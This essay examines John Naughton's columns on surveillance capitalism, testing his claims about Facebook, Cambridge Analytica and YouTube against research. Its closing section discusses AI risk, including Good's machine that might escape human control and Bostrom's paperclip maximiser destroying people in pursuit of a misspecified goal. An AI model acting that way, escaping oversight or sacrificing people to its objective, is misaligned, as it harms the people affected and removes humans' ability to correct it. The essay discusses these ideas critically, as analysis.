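# John Naughton on surveillance capitalism, from Facebook to AI companies

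## What is surveillance capitalism, and what did Naughton and Zuboff say about it in 2019?

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economic system in which companies take human experience as free raw material, record it as data, and sell predictions of behaviour based on that data. Google and Facebook are her main examples. Both give their services away and earn nearly all their revenue from advertisers, who pay to reach the people most likely to respond.

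Zuboff is a professor emerita at Harvard Business School who began studying computers in the workplace in the late 1970s. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) drew on years of visits to workplaces, including paper mills. She argued that computers record tasks as well as automate them, and that managers and workers then struggle over who may read the records. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) extends her account of that struggle from the workplace to everyday life.

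John Naughton writes the technology column of the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. On 20 January 2019 the paper ran his interview with Zuboff, *'The goal is to automate us'* (2019). Naughton explains her book in a long introduction, then questions her about it. Zuboff makes bolder claims in her answers than Naughton does in his introduction, and her critics have mostly challenged those bolder claims.

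Naughton had been using the term for at least a year by then. He filed a short blog post of 18 January 2018, *The 'techlash' goes mainstream* (2018), under the category "Surveillance capitalism". In an essay for the magazine Prospect dated 19 January, *The new surveillance capitalism* (2018), he defined it as an arrangement in which a company provides free services in return for unlimited access to users' personal data, "which are then refined, packaged and sold to advertisers". He applied the label only to Google and Facebook. He thought Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were disruptive but recognisably ordinary businesses with paying customers.

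In Zuboff's version, by contrast, the companies sell predictions and keep the data to make more of them. She also rejects the saying, which Naughton repeated in Prospect, that the user of a free service is the product, and sees the user instead as the source of the raw material.

### From search logs to advertising revenue

Zuboff tells the history in the interview, and in more detail in an article of the same month, *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019). Google had always collected logs of what people searched for and clicked on. At first its staff treated the logs as waste. Then they found that the logs could improve the search engine, since a result that people keep skipping is probably a bad one. Google used the data to improve searches for its users, and made no money from the data.

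In 2001, after the dotcom crash, investors were losing patience, and Google's leaders dropped their declared dislike of advertising. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their adverts appeared beside. Google now also used its logs of past behaviour to estimate how likely a user was to click on a given advert, and matched adverts to pages accordingly. Zuboff calls the data used for this *behavioural surplus*, meaning data beyond what the company needs to run or improve the service. She calls the estimate a *prediction product*.

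A better estimate of how often people will click is worth money to Google, as some invented figures show. Suppose two advertisers want the same space on a page, and each pays its full bid whenever somebody clicks. Advertiser A bids £1, and Google predicts that 1% of viewers will click, so each showing is worth 1p on average. Advertiser B bids only 50p, but its predicted click rate is 3%, so each showing is worth 1.5p. Google earns 50% more on average by taking the lower bid, which it could not know without the predictions.

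Records about individuals can raise revenue further. Suppose half the viewers have lately been reading about whatever B sells and click on its advert 5% of the time, while the other half click 1% of the time. The average is still 3%, but Google can show B's advert to the first half, at 2.5p a showing, and A's advert to everyone else at 1p, for an average of 1.75p. Over a million showings, Google would earn £10,000 by using the highest bid alone, £15,000 by using average click rates, and £17,500 by using the reading records. The records are worth the extra £2,500 in this example, which is why a company would look for more of them.

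Google's revenue rose about 37-fold, from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff treats this rise as the measure of what behavioural surplus could do. It is not an exact measure, because revenue also depends on the number of searches and advertisers, and Zuboff reports that Eric Schmidt, then running the company, credited the auctions that the economist Hal Varian helped to develop. The figures do show that advertising turned a start-up with many users and little income into a very profitable firm in three years.

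The model spread beyond Google. Sheryl Sandberg, a Google executive, became Mark Zuckerberg's deputy at Facebook in 2008, and Zuboff calls her the "Typhoid Mary" of surveillance capitalism, after the cook who infected one New York household after another. According to a review of the book in The Nation, Sandberg aimed to make money from the intimate information Facebook already held. Attributing the spread to one person is a little too simple, because Facebook's Beacon, which broadcast users' activity on other websites to their friends, dates from November 2007, some months before Sandberg arrived.

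Zuboff then describes how the practice spread to insurance, retail, healthcare and cars, and to household devices such as Amazon's Alexa. In *Slouching towards dystopia* (2020), an essay for the New Statesman, Naughton illustrated how odd this would look offline. He asked readers to imagine a shop where a guard takes down their names at the door and an employee follows them with a clipboard, timing their stay in each aisle.

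### Naughton's introduction

In 2019, Naughton began by arguing that people understood very little about the effects of digital technology. He compared his readers to the people of Mainz in 1495, half a century after Gutenberg began printing there, who could not have guessed that the press would contribute to the Reformation or make modern science possible. He credited Zuboff with placing the behaviour of Google and Facebook in the history of capitalism, as the latest stage after mass production and financial capitalism.

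Naughton's own argument is mostly about law and accountability. Google scanned books regardless of copyright and photographed streets without asking anybody. Facebook launched Beacon without telling the people whose activities it reported. The companies did this in territory he described as lawless, "or at any rate law-free". The result is a society of watchers and watched, in which "asymmetry of knowledge translates into asymmetries of power". He wrote that most democracies keep some check on surveillance by the state but almost none on surveillance by companies, which he found intolerable. He thought self-regulation was hopeless because the companies would have to give up the surveillance their business depends on. He quoted Zuboff's book, which compares this to asking a giraffe to shorten its neck.

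Naughton's phrase "almost no regulatory oversight" was exaggerated for Europe in January 2019, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018. In the same interview, Zuboff calls the regulation a good start, though she adds that time will tell.

In the introduction, Naughton writes about monitoring, prediction and secrecy, and never contends that companies can control what people do. His argument would hold even if targeted adverts persuaded hardly anyone, as long as the companies held the data and answered to nobody. He had been less careful a year earlier in Prospect, where he wrote of a potential for "unprecedented manipulation" and called the two companies' advertising systems a licence to destabilise democracy.

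### Zuboff's answers

Zuboff insists that the technology is not to blame. "Technology is the puppet, but surveillance capitalism is the puppet master," she tells Naughton. She argues that one can easily imagine digital technology without surveillance capitalism, but not the reverse. Google's early years support her, since the company used the same logs to serve users before it used them to serve advertisers. Companies therefore cannot excuse what they do as an inevitable result of computers, and legislatures can forbid it.

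Zuboff describes where the system is heading in three stages. Companies first learned that more data made for better predictions. They then learned that more varied data improved predictions further, so they moved from the desktop to the phone and on to people's movements, faces and voices. Finally, she says, they discovered that the surest way to predict behaviour is to intervene and shape it, which she calls *economies of action*. Her examples range from a phrase placed in a Facebook feed to an insurer that shuts off a car's engine when a payment is late. The interview takes its headline from this part of her argument, where she says that it is no longer enough to automate the flow of information about people and that "the goal now is to automate us".

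The third claim is about power. Zuboff asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides, and answers that the companies do in each case. Users see their own posts but not what a company infers from the exclamation marks in them. The public has also lost its old means of pressure, because earlier industrial firms needed ordinary people as customers and workers, whereas Google and Facebook sell to other businesses and employ few people for their size. General Motors had more employees at the worst point of the Depression than either company had at its peak stock-market value.

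Zuboff therefore thinks the usual remedies will fall short. Individuals cannot simply leave, because they need the same services for work, school and friends. Giving people ownership of their data would legitimise the collection of data that should not exist, and she likens it to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work. Users would also not own the inferences firms draw about them, since they never supplied them. Breaking up the largest firms might be sound competition policy, but it would leave smaller firms doing the same thing. Her own proposal, to name the mechanism and then pass new laws that fit it, is much less definite.

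### What Facebook's experiment found

The claim about shaping behaviour most needs evidence, and Zuboff offers Naughton two cases, Facebook's "contagion experiments" and the game Pokémon Go. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the Facebook case, with figures, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

The experiment tested whether people who see fewer cheerful posts from their friends write less cheerfully themselves, and likewise with gloomy posts. For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some posts containing a positive word from one group of users, and some containing a negative word from another. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the News Feed on any one viewing. Each group had its own control group, which lost a comparable share of posts at random. Software then counted the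 positive and negative words among the about 122 million words written by the 689,003 people in the experiment.

| What Facebook reduced | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative posts | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The changes are all in the direction the researchers expected, but they are tiny. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, and the largest here is a tenth of that. A fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word in every thousand. Users in the analysis wrote about 200 words each that week, so that is about one fewer positive word for every five people.

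Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but argue that small effects add up. They calculate that, at Facebook's size in early 2013, even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The arithmetic is fair, but they measured words, which are an uncertain guide to feelings. Zuboff quotes their remark that online messages "may affect a variety of offline behaviors", but this was speculation, since they did not follow anyone offline.

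The researchers also found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote roughly 3% fewer words overall, a result that gets less attention. It was arguably the more useful finding for a company that depends on engagement, the time and activity that users give it. They did describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

The experiment supports Zuboff and Naughton's claims about accountability much better. Facebook altered what hundreds of thousands of people saw and treated their acceptance of its general data policy, which every user accepts on joining, as consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, issued an expression of concern. He noted that Facebook,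 as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on consent, but that its practices may still have fallen short of the principles behind those rules.

Pokémon Go fits the idea of economies of action more closely, because restaurants, bars and shops paid to change players' behaviour by having the game lead players to their doors. Judging the strength of the effect would require knowing how many players bought something they would not have bought otherwise.

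Weak influence can still be profitable, as the invented adverts show. If Google timed B's advert better and raised its click rate from 3% to 4%, each showing would be worth 2p instead of 1.5p, a third more, even though 96 viewers in 100 would still ignore it. The chief data scientist of an American drugstore chain, whom Zuboff cites, likewise talks of moving "just five percent of people". This makes it believable that companies try to shape behaviour and profit when they succeed, but it falls far short of supporting Zuboff's further statement to Naughton that such processes "eliminate any possibility of self-determination".

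### Hype, monopoly and the economics of advertising

Ella Hafermalz, a management scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, criticises this gap in her *Book Review* (2021) of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. She finds the prospect of behaviour modification frightening but "vague and difficult to verify", and notes that the prose turns figurative where she wanted to know what the technology does. Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists, but much of the book rests on patents, speeches and companies' publicity, and people who sell prediction have good reason to exaggerate how well it works. Hafermalz mentions a 2018 lawsuit in which advertisers alleged that Facebook had misled them about how many people their adverts could reach. She warns that critics who keep calling the technology all-powerful may help the companies to sell it. The Economist's Schumpeter columnist similarly complained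 that Zuboff took the genius of Silicon Valley too seriously.

Hafermalz still does not excuse the companies, and she wants more regulation of them and stronger data rights. She doubts their power over people's will, but that doubt does not extend to their collection of data.

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital rights activist, shares the doubt but draws a different conclusion. In *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), a post on his blog Pluralistic summarising his short book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, he argues that Zuboff credits the companies with a "mind-control ray" when they actually have monopolies. If a dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people believe them because they look nowhere else. When four or five firms make up an industry, they can agree on the policy they want and have the spare cash to get it. And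 because Apple alone decides which apps an iPhone can run, the Chinese government had only to order Apple to remove the apps that protected users' privacy. On the podcast Big Tech, he gave the example of advertising cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders, where the seller has found an efficient way to reach an audience without controlling anyone's mind.

Doctorow's mind-control ray is a caricature, since a company can profit from nudging one viewer in a hundred. He is more convincing about the kinds of power he lists, which are easier to document than persuasion and do not depend on it. His remedy is antitrust enforcement. Zuboff rejects that remedy, and had told Naughton the year before that break-ups would only multiply the surveillance companies. Doctorow also thinks the dossiers are dangerous, because the powerful can use them to neutralise opposition.

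Bruce Schneier, the security expert whose line about surveillance being the internet's business model Naughton quotes in his introduction, answered Doctorow the next day on his blog, Schneier on Security (2020). "I think it's both," he wrote. In his view, surveillance capitalism has properties of its own that make it incompatible with a free society, and society's acceptance of monopolies also does great damage. Schneier did not argue the point at length, but it seems right, because breaking up monopolies and passing privacy laws each leave a problem that the other might address. Three small search engines that lived on targeted adverts would each still have a reason to collect the reading records in the example above. A monopolist under a strict privacy law could still dictate to its customers and lobby its regulators.

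Rob Lucas, an editor at New Left Review, raises different kinds of objections in *The Surveillance Business* (2020). He accepts that the term describes something real, though he notes that Zuboff was not the first to use it. He then questions the economics behind it. Using data does not deplete it, so Google could not have used up part of its logs on improving search and kept the rest as "behavioural surplus". The same click can improve the search engine and help price an advert. This is a sound criticism of the metaphor and of the accompanying talk of theft and dispossession. Zuboff's account of the mechanism still holds if "surplus" means a second use of the data, for advertisers rather than users.

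Lucas's next objection, a stronger one, is to Zuboff's view that surveillance capitalism is the dominant form of capitalism. Advertising is a cost to the firms that buy it, and Google and Facebook can take in only what those firms can afford to spend, which limits how far the two companies can drive the rest of the economy. Lucas also doubts that they want perfect prediction. Consumers have finite incomes, so each guaranteed sale for one advertiser would leave less for the others. He thinks an advertising company does best with predictions just good enough to keep several firms bidding for the same customers. He suggests that the idea of an attention economy, in which companies compete for people's attention and sell access to it, may describe the business better.

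Lucas asks why it should matter if Facebook shows him creepy adverts, or even persuades him to buy something, as long as that is all it does with its data. He worries about somebody using such knowledge to tilt an election, track protesters or rank people without telling them, and he faults Zuboff for saying little about the states that do some of this themselves.

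## What did Naughton conclude from Cambridge Analytica and YouTube, and was he right?

In 2017, before most people had heard of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, Naughton argued in his column *Why Facebook is in a hole over data mining* that Facebook's business model allowed political activists to manipulate the site. In March 2018, Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer, Naughton's own paper, that Cambridge Analytica, which had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of more than 50 million Facebook users. Naughton wrote several columns that spring about Facebook, YouTube and their engineers, and some of his conclusions were definite enough to test.

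### How a quiz reached 87 million people

The affair began with a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built into a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife. According to the first reports, about 270,000 people installed the app. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later put the number at about 300,000 in its final letter to Parliament on the affair (ICO, 2020).

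Each of these people authorised the app to read their Facebook data. Under Facebook's rules at the time, the app could also read data about their friends, except those who had blocked this in their privacy settings. If each of 300,000 users gave the app access to 290 friends, with no overlap, the app would reach 87 million people.

Facebook gave the figure of 87 million on 4 April 2018, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users*, Facebook called this its best estimate of the maximum and admitted that it did not know precisely what the app had shared. The ICO found that the data Kogan passed to SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, eventually covered about 30 million American voters.

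Facebook's terms let Kogan collect the data, so he didn't need to hack the site, but they barred him from selling the data on. The ICO's chronology shows how little Facebook did to enforce that ban. In April 2014 the company announced that it would restrict what apps could learn about users' friends, but gave existing apps a grace period. On 6 May, Kogan asked to keep his access beyond May 2015 for research. Facebook refused, saying this would breach its terms, but left the app running for the rest of the grace period. Four weeks later Kogan's company signed a contract to supply SCL with data from the app.

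Naughton reposted the opening of his column about the affair on his blog, Memex, as *Why Facebook can't change* (2018). He wrote that people knew the story of the data but widely misunderstood it. He thought Cambridge Analytica looked like the kind of psychological warfare outfit that political parties had always hired. Its one novelty was *psychographic targeting*, which matches messages to people's inferred personality traits. He concluded that the real problem was Facebook's business model, and said surveillance was to Facebook what oil was to ExxonMobil.

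This is only partly right. Kogan got his data through Facebook's arrangement for app developers, not through its advertising system. Facebook later ended that arrangement, and its advertising business kept growing. A company with the same business model but stricter rules for apps would have avoided the Cambridge Analytica affair.

The inference works better as a claim about political campaigns in general. According to the ICO's letter, AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm, placed adverts for Vote Leave in the 2016 referendum on British membership of the EU. Vote Leave supplied personal data, and AggregateIQ used Facebook's standard tools to build "lookalike audiences" of other users who resembled the people on a list. A campaign didn't need leaked data to do this, because Facebook already held the data and sold the targeting as a service.

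### A scandal or a crisis?

Naughton also predicted that the affair would be a scandal and not a crisis, meaning that after the outrage Facebook would carry on much as before. The penalties were small at first. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, which the company paid in November 2019. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty that year, a record for a privacy case but only about 7% of Facebook's annual revenue. Cambridge Analytica closed in 2018, and its head, Alexander Nix, was disqualified from acting as a company director for seven years.

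In October 2026, a judge imposed a much larger penalty, ordering Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, to pay New Mexico $25 billion. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026), 48 other states had settled similar claims, and Meta will appeal.

Meta has a good chance of paying less than its $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, as Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) explain in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. The jury found that the company and its leaders had made 26 misleading statements on subjects including access to users' data and the handling of hate speech. It multiplied the number of statements by their potential audience in the state to get more than 43 million violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the total would have exceeded $219 billion, and the judge reduced it. The jury's count works out at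 about 1.7 million people per statement, but the state had 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. Legal experts expect Meta to argue that the court should have counted only people who saw the statements.

Even in full, this penalty is for misleading people about data, not for collecting it or using it to sell adverts. Adverts brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), compared with about $55 billion in the whole of 2018. The $25 billion equals about five weeks of advertising revenue at the 2026 rate, but about 40% of Meta's 2025 profit, which Fortune (2026) puts at about $60 billion. Yet Meta's shares rose more than 5% after it published its results, hours after news of the order, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

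Eight years on, Naughton's forecast looks right. The legal trouble that did show in Meta's accounts that quarter concerned teenagers' mental health. A $10 billion settlement with state attorneys general accounted for most of the fall in its operating margin, from 40% a year earlier to 20% (Meta, 2026).

### What Facebook likes reveal

The best-known scientific basis for psychographic targeting is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013). They studied how much a computer could work out about people from the pages and posts they had "liked" on Facebook. Their data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had used an app called myPersonality, which gave them psychological tests and recorded their likes.

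The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes, with a 1 where the person had liked something and a 0 everywhere else. Because almost every entry was 0, they used a standard technique, singular-value decomposition, to find likes that tended to go together. This let them describe most people with 100 scores instead of thousands of entries. They then fitted equations linking the scores to traits they already knew, such as age or party. To check the equations, they fitted them on nine tenths of the volunteers, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every tenth.

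The model distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an accuracy of 85%. Accuracy here means that if one picks a Democrat and a Republican at random, the model gives the Republican the higher "Republican" score 85 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. It is not the percentage of people the model labelled correctly.

Personality was much harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and at most 0.30 for the other three traits. Squaring these figures shows that the predictions accounted for about 18% of the differences between people in openness, and at most 9% in those three traits. Kosinski and colleagues point out that likes predicted openness almost as well as the personality test did. But the test had only 20 questions for all five traits,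 and when people take it twice, their openness scores correlate at just 0.50.

The study is convincing as a warning about privacy. Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers classed as gay had liked anything explicitly gay, yet the model could distinguish gay from straight men with 88% accuracy, by the same measure. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. People cannot guard against inferences like these because they have no way of knowing which of their likes will reveal these traits.

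In *The ethics of working for surveillance capitalists* (2018), another column he excerpted on Memex, Naughton compared the study's three researchers to Leo Szilard and the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He wrote that the physicists had revealed how to blow up the planet, and that the Cambridge researchers had inadvertently found "a way to blow up democracy".

### From predicting a trait to changing a vote

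The study does not support that. Kosinski and colleagues predicted traits that people already had. They did not show anyone a political message, so they could not find out whether one would change anyone's mind. They suggested that an insurer might stress security in adverts for anxious people, but did not test the idea.

Cambridge Analytica is the obvious place to look for the missing evidence. The ICO examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and found a fairly ordinary data business. SCL's analysts mostly used free, widely available software, and the ICO saw no sign that they had their own technology. Their models had some success with the people whose data was used to build them, but their accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone else. The company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an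 exaggeration. Some of the company's staff worried that its publicity didn't match its work.

To be useful, the Facebook data also had to add to what American campaigns already knew. SCL had bought voter files on 160 million people, and such files generally record how often a person has voted and, in many states, the party they registered with. A campaign that can look up a voter's party gains little from a model that guesses it from likes. The files lacked information on personality, which was also what likes predicted worst.

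The ICO did not clear the company of everything. It suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish which data or where. It concluded that the data could not have been used in the EU referendum because they concerned American voters. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed, and some of the devices were damaged or encrypted. A former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had questioned the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was narrow and ignored more recent cases of targeting. The ICO was also investigating breaches of data law, not measuring persuasion. Denham said in her 2018 report, quoted by the Society for Computers and Law in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018), that we may never know whether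 anyone was unknowingly influenced to vote a certain way.

Experiments can get closer to an answer. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025) reports the largest on Facebook itself, with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the vote. Compared with users who still saw the adverts, these people showed no detectable difference in turnout, polarisation or how they rated the candidates. One reason may be that campaigns aimed most of their adverts at their own supporters, often to raise money.

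That experiment measured political adverts as campaigns used them, and a cleverer campaign might do better. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tried to design one by testing many adverts in advance, then using machine learning to choose the best advert for each person. In one of their two studies, where every advert argued for the same policy, this worked at least 70% better on average than the alternatives, such as showing everyone the single best advert. But most of the gain appeared on only one of the two policies they tried, and matching adverts to several characteristics worked no better than matching them to one. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write political messages tailored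 to 8,587 people. The messages persuaded people, but on average the tailored ones did no better than the rest.

Small effects can still decide a close election. Fewer than 80,000 votes across three states gave Trump the presidency in 2016, and no experiment can rule out an effect of that size. Targeted adverts are a reasonable concern for this reason, and because they let a campaign make different promises to different people without anyone noticing. But neither reason makes them comparable to a nuclear bomb, and Naughton had no evidence for the comparison.

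### Why extremism might be good for business

Naughton's column on YouTube, *In surveillance capitalism, extremism is good for business* (2018), bases its argument on advertising revenue rather than personality. YouTube, which Google owns, earns more from adverts when people watch for longer. Its *recommender algorithm*, the software that chooses which video to offer next, therefore favours whatever keeps people watching, and extreme videos do that well. A platform that stopped recommending them would lose revenue, so Naughton concluded that the companies could not afford to fix the problem.

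Naughton's main evidence was a New York Times essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018), *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. While checking quotations in videos of Trump's rallies, she noticed that YouTube had begun recommending white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a second account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended left-wing conspiracy theories. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

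Besides her own viewing, Tufekci cited an investigation by the Wall Street Journal with Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, which found that the site often offered far-right or far-left videos to people who watched mainstream news. She also cited Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, who had searched for "crisis actor", a term from conspiracy theories about school shootings, and followed the recommendations to a network of some 9,000 videos. She admitted that good data were hard to get because Google was reluctant to share any.

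All this shows that extreme recommendations existed and that a curious person could find them. It does not show how many people followed them, or what those people would have watched without them. A viewer who looks for extreme videos leaves the same viewing history as one whom the algorithm led to them. Naughton's argument also needs separate evidence that algorithms favour engagement, that they lead users to extremes, and that they change political views.

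### What tests of the algorithms found

The algorithms almost certainly favour engagement. Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), explained in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected people to watch them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that the algorithm of Twitter, now X, chose for users with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts attacking the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them, which fits Naughton's argument well because it suggests that people can engage with posts they don't want.

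The evidence that YouTube leads people to extremes is much weaker. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) separated the viewer's choices from the algorithm's by having automated accounts watch the same videos that real people had watched, so that YouTube would treat each account as that person. One account then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan material. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

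These results describe YouTube after 2019, when the company changed the algorithm to recommend fewer conspiracy theories and other "borderline" videos. Tufekci may well have been right about the YouTube of 2016. If so, Naughton was wrong that the company could not afford to fix it. YouTube reported a 70% fall that year in Americans' viewing of recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. Its advertising revenue rose from about $15 billion in 2019 to about $36 billion in 2024. He leaves out the advertisers, who do not like to see their brands beside extremists. Several large companies had pulled their adverts from YouTube for that reason in 2017, a year before he wrote.

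Whether algorithms change political views seems to depend on the platform and on what its algorithm promotes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube they had built. The slant had little effect on people's policy opinions, but the experiments were too short to detect a change that takes months.

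Researchers have found that the posts people see on X can affect how they feel about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) describe using a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. Some people saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and others saw more. Over only ten days, those who saw fewer came to feel slightly warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a scale of 100, and those who saw more came to feel colder by about the same amount.

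Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. They did not change party or come to dislike the other side more. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift, apparently because people had started following conservative activists while it was on and kept following them afterwards.

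This is the best evidence so far that a recommender algorithm can change political opinions, and it came eight years after Naughton's column. It supports his worry about the power of platforms more than his explanation of that power. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news organisations, but the experiment could not show whether this was because such posts hold people's attention or because of other choices made at X, which Elon Musk had bought the year before.

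## Why does Naughton treat AI risk as a question about corporations?

Naughton has extended his view of Facebook to artificial intelligence. In two Observer columns, *Rule by robots is easy to imagine* (2018) and *Worried about super-intelligent machines? They are already here* (2021), he argued that we already know what it is like to live with superintelligent machines, which outperform humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, because large corporations fit that description. He reposted the opening of the 2018 column on his blog as *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*.

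### From Good's machine to Facebook

The 2018 column begins with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultra-intelligent" machine that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Those activities include designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Naughton thought such machines would take "longer than you think" to arrive, but that history had already shown what living under them would be like, because corporations have existed since about 1600.

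In 2021 Naughton started instead from the ideas of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, who was giving that year's Reith Lectures on the BBC. Researchers usually call a machine intelligent insofar as it achieves the objectives they give it. Russell thinks building machines to this standard is dangerous outside the laboratory, because nobody can write down everything people care about. The designers of a self-driving car have to balance speed against the safety of passengers and sheep, the law, comfort and politeness. If they leave something out, nothing in the machine's objectives protects it, and a more capable machine will find more ways of sacrificing it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people, without hating them.

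Naughton then says that corporations are machines of this kind. The combined intelligence of their employees far exceeds that of ordinary people and often of governments. They are immensely rich, they outlive their founders, and they exist to increase shareholder value and will "relentlessly do whatever it takes" to achieve that. He uses Facebook as his example, citing a memo that Andrew Bosworth, one of its senior executives, wrote on 18 June 2016. Bosworth argued that because Facebook connects people, "all the work we do in growth is justified", including questionable ways of importing users' contacts and whatever the company might one day have to do in China.

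Naughton called the memo an unambiguous statement of Facebook's overriding objective, but the objective in it is not the one he had just given. Bosworth wrote about growth, and denied that its purpose was to raise the share price. When BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said that he had wanted to start an argument and hadn't agreed with the memo even when he wrote it. That explanation is open to doubt, and growth certainly makes money for a company that sells advertising. But Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Facebook, so the other shareholders can't force it to maximise anything. Facebook is much less single-minded than a paperclip machine, because its goals depend on one man's decisions and its executives argue about them.

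Two science-fiction writers had already published versions of the comparison in December 2017. Charles Stross, in his talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, described corporations as a slow kind of AI. Ted Chiang, in his BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, used the idea to explain why technology executives are so frightened of AI. He thought they imagined a superintelligence as a company like their own, pursuing growth without considering whether it should. Chiang's version is easier to defend than Naughton's because it doesn't require any corporation to be superintelligent.

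### How far corporations resemble superintelligent machines

The comparison is a good explanation of how harm can occur without malice. Suppose a factory can save £1 million by dumping waste in a river, where it will do £50 million of damage. Managers who count only profit will dump it, though they wish nobody any harm. A fine of £5 million will not stop them if inspectors catch one offender in ten, because the expected fine is only £500,000. If inspectors catch three in ten, the expected fine is £1.5 million and dumping no longer pays.

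The same figures also show where the comparison is weak. A government can change what is profitable for a corporation because it can inspect its factories, collect fines and, if necessary, close it down. This may take years, as it did with Facebook after Cambridge Analytica, but the company cannot simply escape. Good added his proviso because an ultra-intelligent machine might escape human control.

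Corporations also depend on people, who can talk to journalists or resign. A few months before Naughton's 2021 column, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the press and regulators thousands of pages of the company's internal research. A company that replaced its staff with AI systems would lose this check and so fit Naughton's description more closely than any company did when he wrote it.

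Some writers also dispute that corporations are superintelligent at all. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom accepts that a large enough and well enough organised group could qualify, but thinks existing organisations fall far short, because they would have to outperform everything we know across a very wide range of tasks. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues in *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* (2018) that a company can do far more work than one person, but its best idea still has to occur to somebody, and somebody else has to recognise that it is good.

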